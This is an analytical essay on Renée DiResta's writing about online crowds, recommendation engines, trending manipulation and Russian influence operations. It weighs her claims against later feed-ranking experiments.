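# Renée DiResta's early writing on recommendation algorithms and online crowds

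## Who is Renée DiResta, and what did she say about crowds online?

Renée DiResta is an American researcher who studies propaganda and manipulation on social media. According to the biography on her website, she spent seven years as a derivatives trader at Jane Street, a New York trading firm, then worked in venture capital and at technology start-ups. She is now an associate research professor at Georgetown University.

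DiResta became interested in online crowds through vaccines. In late 2014 she was looking for a preschool for her son in San Francisco and found schools where fewer than half of the children had their shots. That winter measles broke out among visitors to Disneyland and spread to more than 120 people in California. Richard Pan, a state senator and paediatrician, introduced a bill, SB277, to stop parents from opting out of school vaccine requirements because of personal beliefs. DiResta helped found Vaccinate California, a volunteer group that campaigned for the bill, and the bill became law.

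DiResta went on to study the opponents she met online. In Frontline's *Renee DiResta* (2018), an interview for American public television, she recalled that she was soon comparing notes with a data scientist who tracked the Islamic State's Twitter accounts and saw the same tactics there. In 2018 she led an investigation for the US Senate's intelligence committee into the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran false American personas around the 2016 election. A year later she joined the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online services, and stayed about five years.

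Alongside this work, she wrote four essays for Ribbonfarm, a blog about technology and society, in a series called *The Feed*. *Crowds and Technology* (September 2016) is about what social platforms do to crowds. *There are bots. Look around* (May 2017) compares the manipulation of public debate with the manipulation of stock markets, and *The Digital Maginot Line* (November 2018) describes an information war. *Mediating Consent* (December 2019) returns to crowds and discusses what happens when they last.

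### The vaccine hashtag

A bot is an account that posts automatically, while a sockpuppet is a false identity run by a person who hides who they are. In *Computational Propaganda* (The Yale Review, 2018), DiResta separates misinformation from disinformation by intent. People who spread misinformation believe it, while people who spread disinformation deliberately share what they know is false or misleading. The same story can be disinformation when a propagandist invents it and misinformation when a sincere believer passes it on. She takes the term computational propaganda from Phil Howard and Sam Woolley of Oxford, who use it to mean deliberately spreading misleading material on social media through algorithms, automation and human curation.

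DiResta and a data scientist, Gilad Lotan, studied the fight over SB277 by mapping the tweets that carried the bill's hashtag. In Zena Ryder's *Interview with Renée DiResta*, DiResta says that 0.05% of the accounts produced 26% of the tweets. That would be five accounts out of every 10,000. She had earlier told Frontline that 0.6% of participants produced 25% of the tweets, which would be sixty out of every 10,000. She may have been describing different weeks, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. Both figures suggest that a small share of the accounts wrote about a quarter of the tweets, but those shares differ twelvefold, so the smaller one isn't reliable enough to quote as a precise finding.

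DiResta told Frontline that the activity behind these numbers "wasn't bot activity per se". Organisers posted a YouTube video each night telling followers what to tweet the next day and at whom, and they taught newcomers to queue up posts with automatic tools. Many of the voices came from outside California. The activists were real, but the software, and the extra accounts some of them opened, made them look more numerous. On her own side, Vaccinate California also ran automated accounts in the hashtag because its opponents already did, she told Geoff Kabaservice in *The online misinformation epidemic, with Renée DiResta* (2024), and neither of her percentages separates the two sides.

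The case was striking because opinion on the hashtag didn't match opinion offline. When legislators polled their districts, about 85% of respondents favoured the bill, while by her estimate 99% of the hashtag was against it. The hashtag was also small enough to capture. Corliss (2016), in *#SB277*, reported 133,755 tweets mentioning the bill between late May 2015 and the end of April 2016, or roughly 400 a day on average. At that rate, a hundred tweets a day make up a quarter of the conversation, and a few people with scheduling software can easily post that many between them.

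Accounts that post a lot don't necessarily reach many people. A team led from the University of Sydney followed more than 53,000 randomly chosen active Twitter users in the United States from 2017 to 2019 and found that only a small fraction of the vaccine information they could have seen came from bots, according to Medical Xpress' *Influence of bots on spreading vaccine information not as big as you think* (2020). This is strong evidence against the idea that bots were turning the general public against vaccines. It matters less for SB277, where the important audience was state legislators and their staff, many of whom were looking at the hashtag because people kept tagging them in it. DiResta took her maps to senators and thinks this helped the bill pass, which is plausible, though it is a campaigner's impression.

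### A crowd that never goes home

A year after that campaign, with Donald Trump's candidacy and online harassment mobs both in the news, DiResta tried to define what she had been observing. *Crowds and Technology* takes its theory from two mid-century books. One is *Crowds and Power* (1960) by Elias Canetti, a Bulgarian-born writer who later won the Nobel Prize. Canetti starts from the fear of being touched by something unknown. In a crowd, he writes, people lose that fear, along with the sense of distance and rank that separates them in ordinary life. They like the feeling and will accept almost any shared purpose or enemy that keeps it going.

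Canetti divides crowds into open and closed. An open crowd forms spontaneously, draws in whoever sees it, and usually destroys something. It breaks up once it has done so or when it stops growing. A closed crowd, such as a church in DiResta's example, has boundaries and lasting members, and gives up rapid growth for permanence. Closed crowds sometimes burst open, which Canetti calls "the eruption", but more often they become institutions.

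DiResta describes Twitter as the open crowd. People rush together around a hashtag that names a cause or a grievance, and the mass pile-on against one person replaces the stoning or the toppled statue. Facebook is a "warren of closed crowds", made up of groups of friends and interest groups, each with its own customs, where people mostly use their real names. She then explains what a platform does to each of the four traits that Canetti finds in every crowd.

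| Canetti's trait | DiResta's version for platforms |
|---|---|
| The crowd always wants to grow | It always can, since no street or square limits it |
| Its members are equal | They all have a megaphone, but there is more deception, suspicion and manipulation among them |
| It loves density | Digital identities pack closer together than bodies |
| It needs a direction | Clickbait makes directions cheap to produce |

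Equality changes the most when crowds move online. People in a square can see who is next to them, but online that person may be a paid commenter or a sockpuppet. Everybody knows this, so members of the same crowd accuse one another of being shills and bots. The crowds Canetti described were already prone to feeling persecuted from outside and betrayed from within, and on a platform they have reasonable grounds for feeling that way.

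DiResta's central claim, however, is that digital crowds never have to disperse. People in a street crowd go home when they get tired and hungry, or when the statue comes down. Online, while some members sleep, others in a different time zone carry on, and those who slept can search the record in the morning and rejoin, even if the cause has changed overnight. Online crowds also don't physically tear anything down, so their members don't get the emotional release that used to end the episode. She concludes that these crowds live in "a perpetual state of simmering crowd-fury and crowd-paranoia".

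DiResta writes that the sub-crowds around particular hashtags form and dissolve quickly, while "the broader crowd" on Twitter persists. That broader crowd is closer to a standing pool of available people than to a crowd in Canetti's sense, since he held that a crowd exists only as long as it has a goal it has not reached. DiResta's answer is her point about direction, that if members will take up any cause in order to stay together, a change of cause does not end the crowd. This seems right for a core of heavy users who go from one fight to the next, but much less obviously right for someone who joins one pile-on and goes back to posting about football.

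Some later work fits the version with the pool. *Shockwavelike Behavior across Social Media* (Manrique, Huo and colleagues, 2023) presents a mathematical theory of online communities that form around hatred of some target. Individual communities in the data appear suddenly, grow by merging, and may break up all at once, but the people and the hostility outlast any one community, and such communities as a whole thrive despite pressure from moderators.

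DiResta offered no measurements of this kind in 2016. Canetti's book, which she calls "more literary than academic", ranges from tribal societies to the Third Reich in search of resemblances, which are easy to find. Testing the persistence claim would require knowing how many members of one mob join another a few days later, and whether they are any angrier than people who joined neither. She was still asking for such research six years later. In *How Online Mobs Act Like Flocks Of Birds* (2022), DiResta compares online crowds with starlings, each of which adjusts its flight to the seven or so birds nearest to it, and concedes that "we don't know enough about how people believe and act together as groups".

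### Small crowds and their power

She also draws on Eric Hoffer, whose *The True Believer* (1951) is about the people in mass movements. Hoffer thought that movements were interchangeable because religious, nationalist and revolutionary causes all recruit from the same discontented people, who want change badly enough to ignore any fact that threatens their hope of it. In his account, three kinds of people lead a movement in turn. Men of words, such as propagandists and novelists, give the discontented their ideas. Fanatics then use those ideas to form a crowd. Finally, men of action take charge and build institutions.

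DiResta briefly applies Hoffer's scheme to online platforms. In her version, platforms let men of words publish for free, whether or not what they write is true, and the persistent crowd gives them a supply of potential fanatics who are already organised and waiting. A mob therefore becomes a social movement, and then a current of public opinion, faster than it used to. She casts Trump as the man of action, citing an essay by the journalist Andrew Sullivan in support. Hoffer's scheme has the same weakness as Canetti's, perhaps to a greater degree, because anybody who succeeds in politics after a noisy campaign can be cast as the man of action in hindsight.

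From these materials she predicted four effects on society:

- The passionate ends of the political spectrum will dominate public conversation, and moderates will fall quieter still.
- Crowds will get better at moving public opinion, and will do it faster.
- Small groups will gain power over institutions, because nobody can easily judge the size of a virtual crowd.
- Harassment will matter more. An online crowd consists only of the people who speak up, so the cheapest way to shrink it is to frighten them into silence, and the group most willing to do this gets the largest share of the conversation.

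DiResta had seen for herself what she predicted about small groups. A politician in Canetti's day could look out of the window and count the people climbing the fence, but a legislator with a full Twitter feed cannot tell whether the messages reflect a growing public opinion or a few dozen determined people. The appearance of wide support may also win some real support. She documented the pattern on other services in *Of Virality and Viruses* (2018), which cites researchers who found in 2015 that 75% of vaccine-related posts on Pinterest, a site for sharing images and bookmarks, were negative, although opponents of vaccination were a small minority of the population.

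DiResta also wrote that the faster movement of opinion had helped make society more equal and tolerant. She compared the platforms to early industry, which brought great benefits but polluted freely until environmentalists pushed back.

### From crowds to factions

In *Crowds and Technology*, written in 2016, DiResta saw the open crowd as the dangerous one. Facebook, she wrote, "doesn't need rage to grow", and people did not go there for mob justice. Three years later, *Mediating Consent* described closed groups as the main problem. It said that Facebook's recommendation system, which suggests groups to join, offered conspiracy groups next to ordinary hobby groups ("come for the natural parenting, stay for the chemtrails"). The communities where conspiracy theories took hold, it said, had "come to resemble decentralized cults".

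The two essays don't entirely contradict each other, because the earlier one also says that radicalisation happens through the recommendation engine, though this doesn't fit well with the reassuring picture of Facebook. DiResta had got the warning sign wrong. She was watching for rage, but people who like and trust one another can talk themselves into believing almost anything without much of it. In *The Crowd Contagion, Consensus, and the Power of the Collective*, the chapter on crowds in her book *Invisible Rulers* (2024), she keeps Canetti's division but says that closed crowds on Facebook, Discord and WhatsApp can also become extreme or even violent. The correction is sensible, but it makes the theory less useful. If both kinds of crowd can turn dangerous, the division no longer helps anyone work out where to look for danger, only whether to expect a sudden pile-on or a slow hardening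 of belief.

The slow kind produces what she calls factions, which are communities with their own norms, media, trusted authorities and accepted facts. She explains why they matter by drawing on the journalist Walter Lippmann. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that people live in "pseudo-environments", partial pictures of the world that they build from their own daily concerns. He thought they had no time to study tariffs or epidemics, so experts should do that for them and advise those in power, who would then use the press to persuade the public. Lippmann called this the manufacture of consent and thought that democracy needed it. Noam Chomsky later made the phrase famous by using it as a criticism.

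DiResta has some sympathy with both. A few newspapers and networks did once give Americans a roughly common account of events, but that arrangement failed them when governments lied, as they did about Vietnam and Iraq. Blogs broke the monopoly, but most bloggers had hardly any readers. Social platforms then supplied huge audiences and sorted them by interest. In her view, consent is still manufactured, but influencers now do it separately within each faction, often with fewer scruples than the old press. She calls the result an "Archipelago of Dissensus". The people on each island trust one another but distrust, and often despise, the authorities and facts of the next island, and no institution has enough people's trust to link them.

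Her main example is the 2019 impeachment hearings. Everyone heard the same witnesses, but the *New York Times* and its readers saw the former ambassador Marie Yovanovitch as a courageous truth-teller, while Fox News presented her as a partisan taking part in a coup. The example illustrates dissensus well, but it is poor evidence of what causes it, since a newspaper and a cable channel can disagree without Facebook groups. DiResta grants that the established press has itself become factional, partly to please subscribers. She also asserts, without measuring it, that Americans used to perceive reality more uniformly. Lippmann is weak support for that claim, because he complained in 1922 that people already lived in different worlds. Perhaps Americans were always divided this way, and the three television networks never showed the groups to one another.

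### What to do about factions

DiResta turns to James Madison for remedies. In Federalist No. 10 (1787), he argued that the causes of faction are "sown in the nature of man" and cannot be removed, so a sound constitution limits the damage they do. She proposes taking the same approach to the internet and considers several ways to do so.

Platforms could redesign their recommendations to steer fewer people into malign communities. They could also moderate whole groups. Reddit banned some of its nastiest forums in 2015, and a 2017 study that DiResta cites found that their members behaved better afterwards, even those who moved to neighbouring forums, where the existing customs held. This is the firmest evidence in the essay, though a study of Reddit provides little evidence about people who leave the site. DiResta herself wrote in *How Online Mobs Act Like Flocks Of Birds* that crowds scatter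 under moderation and soon gather again elsewhere.

Her other suggestions are more tentative. She mentions mediators who belong to several factions and can translate between them, and an experiment called America in One Room, which showed that opponents could still compromise when they met face to face. She doubts this would work online, where people can't read each other's expressions. She also mentions Wikipedia as a place where strangers do negotiate a shared set of facts. Facebook, meanwhile, was planning to move people into encrypted private groups, where neither journalists nor its own moderators could see what factions were telling their members.

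DiResta gives Madison's remedy as federalism and asks what the federal system of the internet would be, but leaves the question open. Federalist No. 10 rests much of its case on size, though. Madison thought that in a large republic, people who share a dangerous passion would be scattered and would find it hard to discover their own strength and act together. Hashtags and recommended groups have removed that obstacle, so his remedy is harder to borrow than the essay suggests.

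In *Renée DiResta on the epistemologies of content moderation* (2023), DiResta told Matthew Sheffield that her answer was "very dissatisfying" and blamed a failure of imagination. In 2019 she had assumed that everyone would stay on the same few platforms and somehow learn to coexist there. By 2023 she expected people to move to federated networks such as Mastodon, where each community sets its own moderation rules. She enjoyed using these networks, but the move still felt to her like giving up, because people in different communities still have to agree that a tornado is coming.

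## How did she think recommendation systems and trending lists serve propaganda?

The factions that DiResta described in 2019 form partly because software introduces their members to one another. She had explained how that software works in a 2018 essay for The Yale Review, starting with how platforms make money.

Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube sell advertising, so they earn more the longer people stay. They record what each user follows, clicks on and likes, and use the resulting profile to choose the ads and posts that user sees. Platforms and advertisers learned from their own measurements that emotional material, including material that made people angry, got more of a response. Users were also posting far more than anyone could read, and the platforms replaced newest-first feeds with feeds that software ranked for each person. This arrangement helps propagandists even if nobody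 at the company wants propaganda, because the ranking software counts reactions and a false story that enrages people gets many.

DiResta told Frontline that if someone shares a baby picture and a news article, friends usually like the picture at once, so the software shows it to more friends and ranks the article lower. Sensational news rose the same way, as did clickbait until the platforms decided that its publishers were gaming the system and ranked it lower. Since platforms already controlled what people saw, she thought they should also consider how it affected those people.

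Daphne Keller, a lawyer who worked at Google until 2015 and was later DiResta's colleague at Stanford, thinks this kind of account puts too much weight on advertising. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, she points out that people pay for gossip magazines at the checkout, that they forwarded dubious political emails in the 1990s, and that false election stories go viral on WhatsApp, which has no ads or ranking. Her examples show that people will spread junk without help, but ranking could still add to the problem, and a subscription service that ranked posts by clicks would presumably have the same trouble.

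### Search and trending

Search engines rank pages by signals that publishers can influence, most easily when there is little competition. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd of Data & Society, a research institute, use the term "data void" for a search that brings up few results, so that the few people who write about the subject determine what searchers find. DiResta's example is the vitamin K shot, a routine injection for newborns. It isn't a vaccine, but anti-vaccine activists wrote about it constantly, while medical authorities published almost nothing in reply. She wrote that in 2018 a search for the phrase returned almost entirely anti-vaccine propaganda.

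A void in search results is more useful to propagandists when another system directs people to it. Facebook recommended Pizzagate to DiResta before she had heard of this false story that Hillary Clinton and other Democrats ran a child-trafficking ring from a pizza parlour in Washington. When she looked it up on Google, she found only explanations from its promoters, because journalists hadn't yet written about it. A less suspicious user could easily have taken the results as confirmation that the story was true.

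Trending lists pick out words, links and hashtags that many accounts are sharing at once. Propagandists can flood a hashtag that is already popular, or use bots and false personas to make a new topic trend, which creates what DiResta calls "manufactured consensus". Vice's *The Bots That Are Changing Politics* (2017), which she wrote with five other researchers, describes how the most effective networks divide the work. Sockpuppets start a conversation, thousands of "amplifier bots" repeat it, "approval bots" add likes and replies to make it look respectable, and other bots harass opponents until they leave.

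In DiResta's account, propagandists who get a topic trending mainly want press coverage. Reporters who notice the topic may treat it as genuine. If they debunk it, they still spread it, and if they ignore it, propagandists can tell distrustful audiences that the press is hiding the truth. DiResta concludes that once something has trended, "the propagandist has won the battle". That goes too far, because if coverage, debunking and silence all count as victory, no trending topic could fail, not even a hashtag that trended for an afternoon without changing anyone's mind.

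Her best-known case may not involve manipulation either. Facebook once had editors overseeing its trending list, but it removed them after allegations that they were biased against conservatives. The list then promptly showed a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly. The story qualified because enough users had shared it. The episode is good evidence that the software couldn't check facts, but real people may have done all the sharing.

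### How a system comes to suggest a conspiracy theory

Recommendation engines offer people things they haven't asked for, and DiResta describes two ways they choose what to offer. Content-based filtering offers more of what a person has already chosen, so someone who buys gardening books sees more of them. Collaborative filtering offers what similar people have chosen. Pinterest, for instance, may show healthy recipes to people who save fitness posts, because many people who like one also like the other.

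Collaborative filtering can lead users to a conspiracy theory. Suppose a platform has 10,000 users. Of these, 200 belong to an anti-vaccine group, 100 belong to a group about chemtrails (the belief that aircraft trails are chemicals sprayed on purpose), and 50 belong to both. The average user has a 1% chance of being in the chemtrails group, but an anti-vaccine member has a 25% chance (50 of 200), which is 25 times the average. So the system suggests the chemtrails group to the other 150 anti-vaccine members. It can do this using only lists of each group's members, without any information about vaccines or aircraft.

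If 30 of those 150 people accept, the chemtrails group grows to 130 members, 80 of whom are also in the anti-vaccine group. A member of the anti-vaccine group is then about 31 times as likely as average to be in the chemtrails group (40% against 1.3%). This strengthens the statistical basis for making the same suggestion to the next person who joins the anti-vaccine group, though the system's own suggestions created part of the overlap.

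DiResta writes that the recommendation engine "isn't wrong" about such people, because the best predictor of belief in one conspiracy theory is belief in another. But the platform chooses what the engine calculates. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 users belong to a group for selling second-hand furniture, including 60 of the original anti-vaccine members. A system that counts shared members would suggest furniture, with 60, ahead of chemtrails, with 50. A system that compares each group's popularity among anti-vaccine members with its popularity among all users would suggest chemtrails, because anti-vaccine members are no more likely than other users to belong to the furniture group. Real systems use many more signals. Facebook's also favoured groups with rapid growth and many active conversations, DiResta told Ryder, and a group of excited conspiracy theorists would do well on both.

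Much of her evidence for this came from her own accounts. While she was running a pro-vaccine page, Facebook kept recommending anti-vaccine material to her, and its advertising tool offered her only anti-vaccine interests to target. She told Twitter that if she followed one Islamic State account, the site would suggest three more. These experiences show that the systems made such suggestions, but not how many people accepted them. DiResta told Frontline that she could watch an anti-vaccine group grow but couldn't see whether its members had searched for it or Facebook had sent them, and she called her evidence from Facebook "very anecdotal".

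### The stock market comparison

DiResta had seen software distort a market before. In *There are bots. Look around*, her 2017 essay for Ribbonfarm, she compares social media with the early days of high-frequency trading, in which computers place large numbers of orders very fast and hold what they buy only briefly. She thinks that some of these strategies improve the market, but others are ways of cheating:

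- **Quote stuffing** means flooding a stock with thousands of orders and cancellations, to slow down and confuse other traders.
- **Spoofing** means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, so that others see supply or demand that doesn't exist.
- **Layering** is spoofing at several prices at once, which makes the false demand look deeper.

She compares bots that flood a hashtag with posts to quote stuffing. Sockpuppets posing as a grassroots movement resemble spoofed orders because they show false support to get real people to respond. A network of sockpuppets with different personas that all seem to agree closely resembles layering.

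In finance, regulators are responsible for stopping this. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US regulator, worked with FINRA, which the financial industry funds to regulate itself. FINRA introduced licensing and other requirements for high-frequency trading firms, and some exchanges banned particular strategies. Online, each platform policed its own site while campaigns ran across all of them. DiResta proposed that the technology companies set up their own self-regulator, which she thought they might accept more easily than government rules. She also appealed to their interests. Social networks like to tell investors that their value rises steeply with the number of users, and she added that "they have to be real users".

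However, a voluntary regulator needs members who want it to work, and the Vice essay gives a reason to doubt that they would. Fake users may ruin a platform in the long run, but they make it look busy in the meantime, and the essay says that bot activity improved the figures marketers used to justify spending money on social media.

The comparison with markets has deeper problems. A share price eventually depends on something outside the market, such as the company's profits, and a trader who bought because of fake orders can work out the loss. Ideas have no equivalent price. A poll can sometimes substitute for one, as it did for SB277, but it measures what people think, not whether they are right.

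Cheating is also harder to define. The activists who queued up tweets against SB277 believed what they were posting, unlike a spoofer, who places orders without intending to trade. Replying to a reader beneath the essay, DiResta wrote that real people acting together were probably more to blame than bots for driving people off Twitter. Regulators can forbid traders to place deceptive orders, but because the law protects political speech, an American government agency generally can't forbid citizens to send the same sincere message a thousand times.

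### The right to speak and the right to an audience

DiResta addressed the free-speech problem by distinguishing between hosting content and amplifying it, which means showing it to more people. She told Frontline that nobody was arguing for removing every anti-vaccine or flat-earth group. She does not object to a platform hosting such material for users who look for it, but if the platform works out who is likely to believe a conspiracy theory and offers it to them, she holds it partly responsible for what follows. The Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithmic Megaphones and Free Speech* (2018), a notice for one of her articles, raises the question of whether a right to speak is also a right to reach millions of people. Keller quotes her answer that "free speech is not the same as free reach."

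This distinction works best for unprompted suggestions and fits search badly. A parent who searches for "vitamin K shot" has asked for something, so by DiResta's rule the platform has only answered a request. But the parent wanted medical information, and DiResta presents the results as one of the clearest failures in the system.

Keller accepts the distinction as a guide for companies, which have no duty to promote anybody, but she objects to writing it into law. In a case that Playboy brought over restrictions on cable television pornography, the US Supreme Court struck down the restrictions and held that a law that burdens speech because of its content must pass the same strict test as a law that bans it. An order to rank lawful posts lower would therefore be about as hard to defend as an order to delete them. Companies that feared being sued would also demote much lawful speech to be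 safe, and the people who wrote it might never notice. Keller sees little point in a separate rule for demoting posts that are already illegal, because the law should require deletion if platforms can identify them reliably, and demotion will involve the same mistakes if they can't.

Keller also doubts that anyone can define a feed without amplification. If 50 people a user follows share the same post, a strict newest-first feed shows it 50 times. Showing it once would be more pleasant, but that is a ranking decision. Newest-first feeds also reward whoever posts most often, including bots. She is more hopeful about "circuit breakers" that slow anything spreading very fast, though she notes that these would have held back the video of George Floyd's death. She prefers privacy and competition laws that would give users more control over how platforms rank things for them.

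These are strong objections to a law, but they hardly apply to DiResta's main request, that platforms change their own recommendations. The industry regulator she proposed would also avoid many of the constitutional problems, provided that the government didn't direct it. She has since become warier of judging content at all. According to Stanford University's account of her views, she supports removing networks of fake accounts but is sceptical of broad moderation, especially when users can't find out why a post was removed. In March 2026, DiResta wrote that two jury verdicts on harm from platform design showed the limits of treating every platform issue as a question of speech.

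### Does ranking make people more extreme?

In 2018 DiResta reported that researchers were deeply concerned that recommendation engines might be suggesting "increasingly extreme content" to the people most prone to radicalisation. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, she told Ryder that YouTube had made major changes and that researchers had found it recommending conspiracy theories significantly less. Facebook had begun removing anti-vaccine groups from its recommendations at the end of 2019, and later removed groups devoted to militias and to the QAnon conspiracy theory. But when asked what one thing she would change about misinformation, DiResta still chose the recommendation and ranking systems for the short term.

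Researchers audited YouTube's recommendations repeatedly between 2019 and 2023. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) write in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that research on YouTube and Google's search engine has found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see ever more of what they already believe. An audit done after YouTube improved its recommendations can't establish what the earlier system did in 2016.

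Experiments on feeds can show whether ranking changes people, at least over weeks or months. Most measure affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party rather than disagreement about policy. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to newest-first feeds. These users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their attitudes didn't detectably change.

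Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its ranked feed or its newest-first feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, those switched to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the ranking off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. So an experiment that only turns ranking off, as Meta's did, can miss an effect that ranking has already had. Still, neither switch changed affective polarisation, and the people whose views shifted came from a minority who had previously avoided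 X's default setting.

Other researchers left ranking on and changed what it favoured. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* under another title in 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent their feeds to a language model, which picked out posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving these posts down for some people and adding more of them for others. Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The study supports the idea that hostile posts make people more hostile.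 It gives less support to DiResta's account of why platforms show them, because although political posts got more engagement than other posts, the hostile ones got no more than moderate political ones.

The effect seems to last. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. Some promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, while others added reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, which would undo about two and a half years of its long-run growth in America. Support for political violence didn't change. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a less divisive ranking doesn't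 necessarily drive users away. These small effects might be larger if a whole platform changed its ranking, since politicians and journalists would adapt what they post, but the experiment couldn't test that.

Divisions may also form without much help from ranking. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform with 500 users. A language model controlled what each user posted, shared and followed, using a profile based on American survey data. About 92% of the resulting links joined users on the same side. The basic version gave popular posts extra exposure, but the partisan clusters remained when Larooij and Törnberg replaced this with a newest-first selection. Attention spread more evenly, with the most-followed user falling from about 203 followers to 56, but the link between extreme views and influence grew stronger.

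A language model may exaggerate how partisan people are, so this is only suggestive. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives some reason to trust the method, because its 13,835 simulated users responded to extra news in their feeds in the same direction as people had in a comparable experiment. But it tested what users engage with, while Larooij and Törnberg's result depends on whom simulated users choose to follow.

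None of this research tracks the people DiResta worried about most. If one user in 50 belonged to an anti-vaccine group, as in the invented example, Stray and colleagues' sample would contain fewer than 200 of them, spread over six conditions. Even a large change in their beliefs would barely move the average. Her examples are also mostly about groups and accounts that platforms suggest, whereas most of these experiments rearranged posts. Gauthier and colleagues' finding about follows is the closest evidence, because someone who joins a group on a platform's suggestion also stays connected to it after the suggestions stop.

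## What does "The Digital Maginot Line" argue, and is war the right picture?

DiResta's November 2018 Ribbonfarm essay, "The Digital Maginot Line", is about people who try to exploit ranking, whereas the feed experiments measure what ranking does when nobody in particular is trying to exploit it. She argued that the hoaxes, troll campaigns and election scandals of the previous few years were battles in one "Information World War", although the press and the platforms treated them as separate problems. She called it a warm war, more active than a cold war but without open, declared fighting.

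The combatants in her account range from governments to pranksters. Some governments run trolls against their own citizens, as she says Rodrigo Duterte's did in the Philippines, and others run them abroad, as Russia's did in 2016. In Myanmar, military teams used social media to incite genocide. The Islamic State recruited openly and operated on a much larger scale than the Russians. In her essay for The Yale Review, she writes that it had between 46,000 and 70,000 Twitter accounts in December 2014, while Twitter linked fewer than 4,000 to Russia's Internet Research Agency. She also includes conspiracy theorists and pranksters, many of whom don't understand the damage they do.

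DiResta links these groups because they use the same tools and ignore the platforms' rules. That is a weak reason to call their activity one war, since they had different aims and no common command. But it shows that the platforms had weaknesses anybody could exploit, and much of her advice follows from that alone.

She next argues that the territory the combatants are fighting over is the human mind, and that "if you aren't a combatant, you are the territory." Whoever wins over enough minds can influence culture, policy and elections.

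She then explains why they chose this target. Governments had expected cyberwar to mean attacks on power grids and other critical systems, so they built defences and threatened retaliation. Hacking a grid is slow, expensive and widely recognised as a hostile act. Manipulating opinion costs very little, and advertising revenue can make it profitable. Hardly anyone was guarding against it either, because the American agencies with the most technical skill had to avoid operations that might involve American citizens. DiResta feared that a better version of the Internet Research Agency's 2014 hoax about an explosion at a Louisiana chemical plant could start real fighting in a tense country.

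Her title refers to the last step, that defenders prepare for the previous attack. Between the world wars, France built the Maginot Line, a line of fortresses along its border with Germany, but stopped at the Ardennes forest, which experts thought no army could cross. In 1940 Germany sent a million men and 1,500 tanks through the forest while a small decoy force faced the Line.

### Bots, personas and the bot law

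DiResta describes a standard method for the years 2014 to 2016 that divided the work between bots and sockpuppets, as she and her co-authors had already described in Vice. The operators chose a message that served a long-term story and had some connection to the day's news. The bots made it look popular, while people running the most carefully built sockpuppets brought it to sympathetic influencers and reporters, with whom some had long-standing relationships. If the press covered the message, a correction might follow, but few people would read the correction.

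By 2018 the platforms had made bots much less useful. Twitter gave less weight to low-quality accounts, and Facebook had dropped its trending list. DiResta wrote that skilled operators were therefore moving from automation to infiltration. Their personas joined real communities and got real people to share material they already agreed with.

California had just passed a law against bots, and DiResta was right that it would miss the operators she worried about most. The law forbids using a bot to deceive people in the state about whether it is artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It counts an account as a bot only if all or nearly all of its posts are automatic, so it doesn't cover an employee in St Petersburg who poses as a Texan patriot and types posts by hand.

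She went further and called such narrow fixes "a wasted effort", which doesn't fit her own account. Twitter's changes had worked against bots, and attackers had replaced them with personas. A bot costs almost nothing, while a convincing persona takes wages, training and months of work. Forcing attackers to use a more expensive method achieves something, though how much depends on how far personas outperform bots, and she doesn't estimate that.

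### What she wanted done

DiResta divided the work between government and the platforms. The government would impose consequences serious enough to deter interference, write a national doctrine for information operations that would still apply when the adversary or the technology changed, and share threat intelligence with the companies. Platforms would do most of the immediate policing, since only they can see all the activity on their services. She wanted them to work out, before releasing a new feature, how different attackers might abuse it. She also wanted regulators to press them to pursue the most capable attackers, because a company could otherwise just report that it had caught plenty of mediocre ones.

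"The Digital Maginot Line" doesn't say what the deterrent would be. Nuclear deterrence depends on knowing who fired the missile, but sockpuppets are designed to hide who is behind them.

The essay is also vague about the limits of free speech. DiResta thought that a commitment to free expression, admirable in peacetime, became "a sucker position" in an information war because propagandists could call any moderation censorship. She wanted an understanding of free speech "hardened" against these conditions, but she didn't say which posts it would allow a platform to remove. One reader, Amin, replied that any permanent agency for countering influence would end up serving whichever faction controlled it, and suggested choosing its members at random, like a jury.

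### The study for the Senate

A month later, DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues published *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, a study of the Russian operation that examined material Facebook, Twitter and Google's parent company had given to the Senate's intelligence committee. An engagement here is a single act, such as a like, share or comment.

| Platform | Accounts | Posts | Engagements |
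|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 3,841 | 10.4 million | 73 million, on original tweets |
| Instagram | 133 | 116,000 | 187 million |
| Facebook | 81 pages | 61,500 | 77 million |
| YouTube | 17 channels | 1,100 videos | No figure |

Instagram was the surprise, because public attention had been on Facebook and Twitter. However, the team warned that paid "click farms" might have produced some of the Instagram engagement.

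The agency targeted Black Americans more than any other group. Thirty of its Facebook pages were for Black audiences, 25 for the right and seven for the left, and 96% of its YouTube videos were about police brutality or Black Lives Matter. Most posts encouraged people to take pride in their group, with political messages mixed in. As the election approached, the agency used its right-wing pages to warn that Hillary Clinton would steal the election, and its pages for Black audiences to urge people to stay at home or vote for a minor candidate. It consistently favoured Donald Trump on its right-wing pages and opposed Clinton nearly everywhere.

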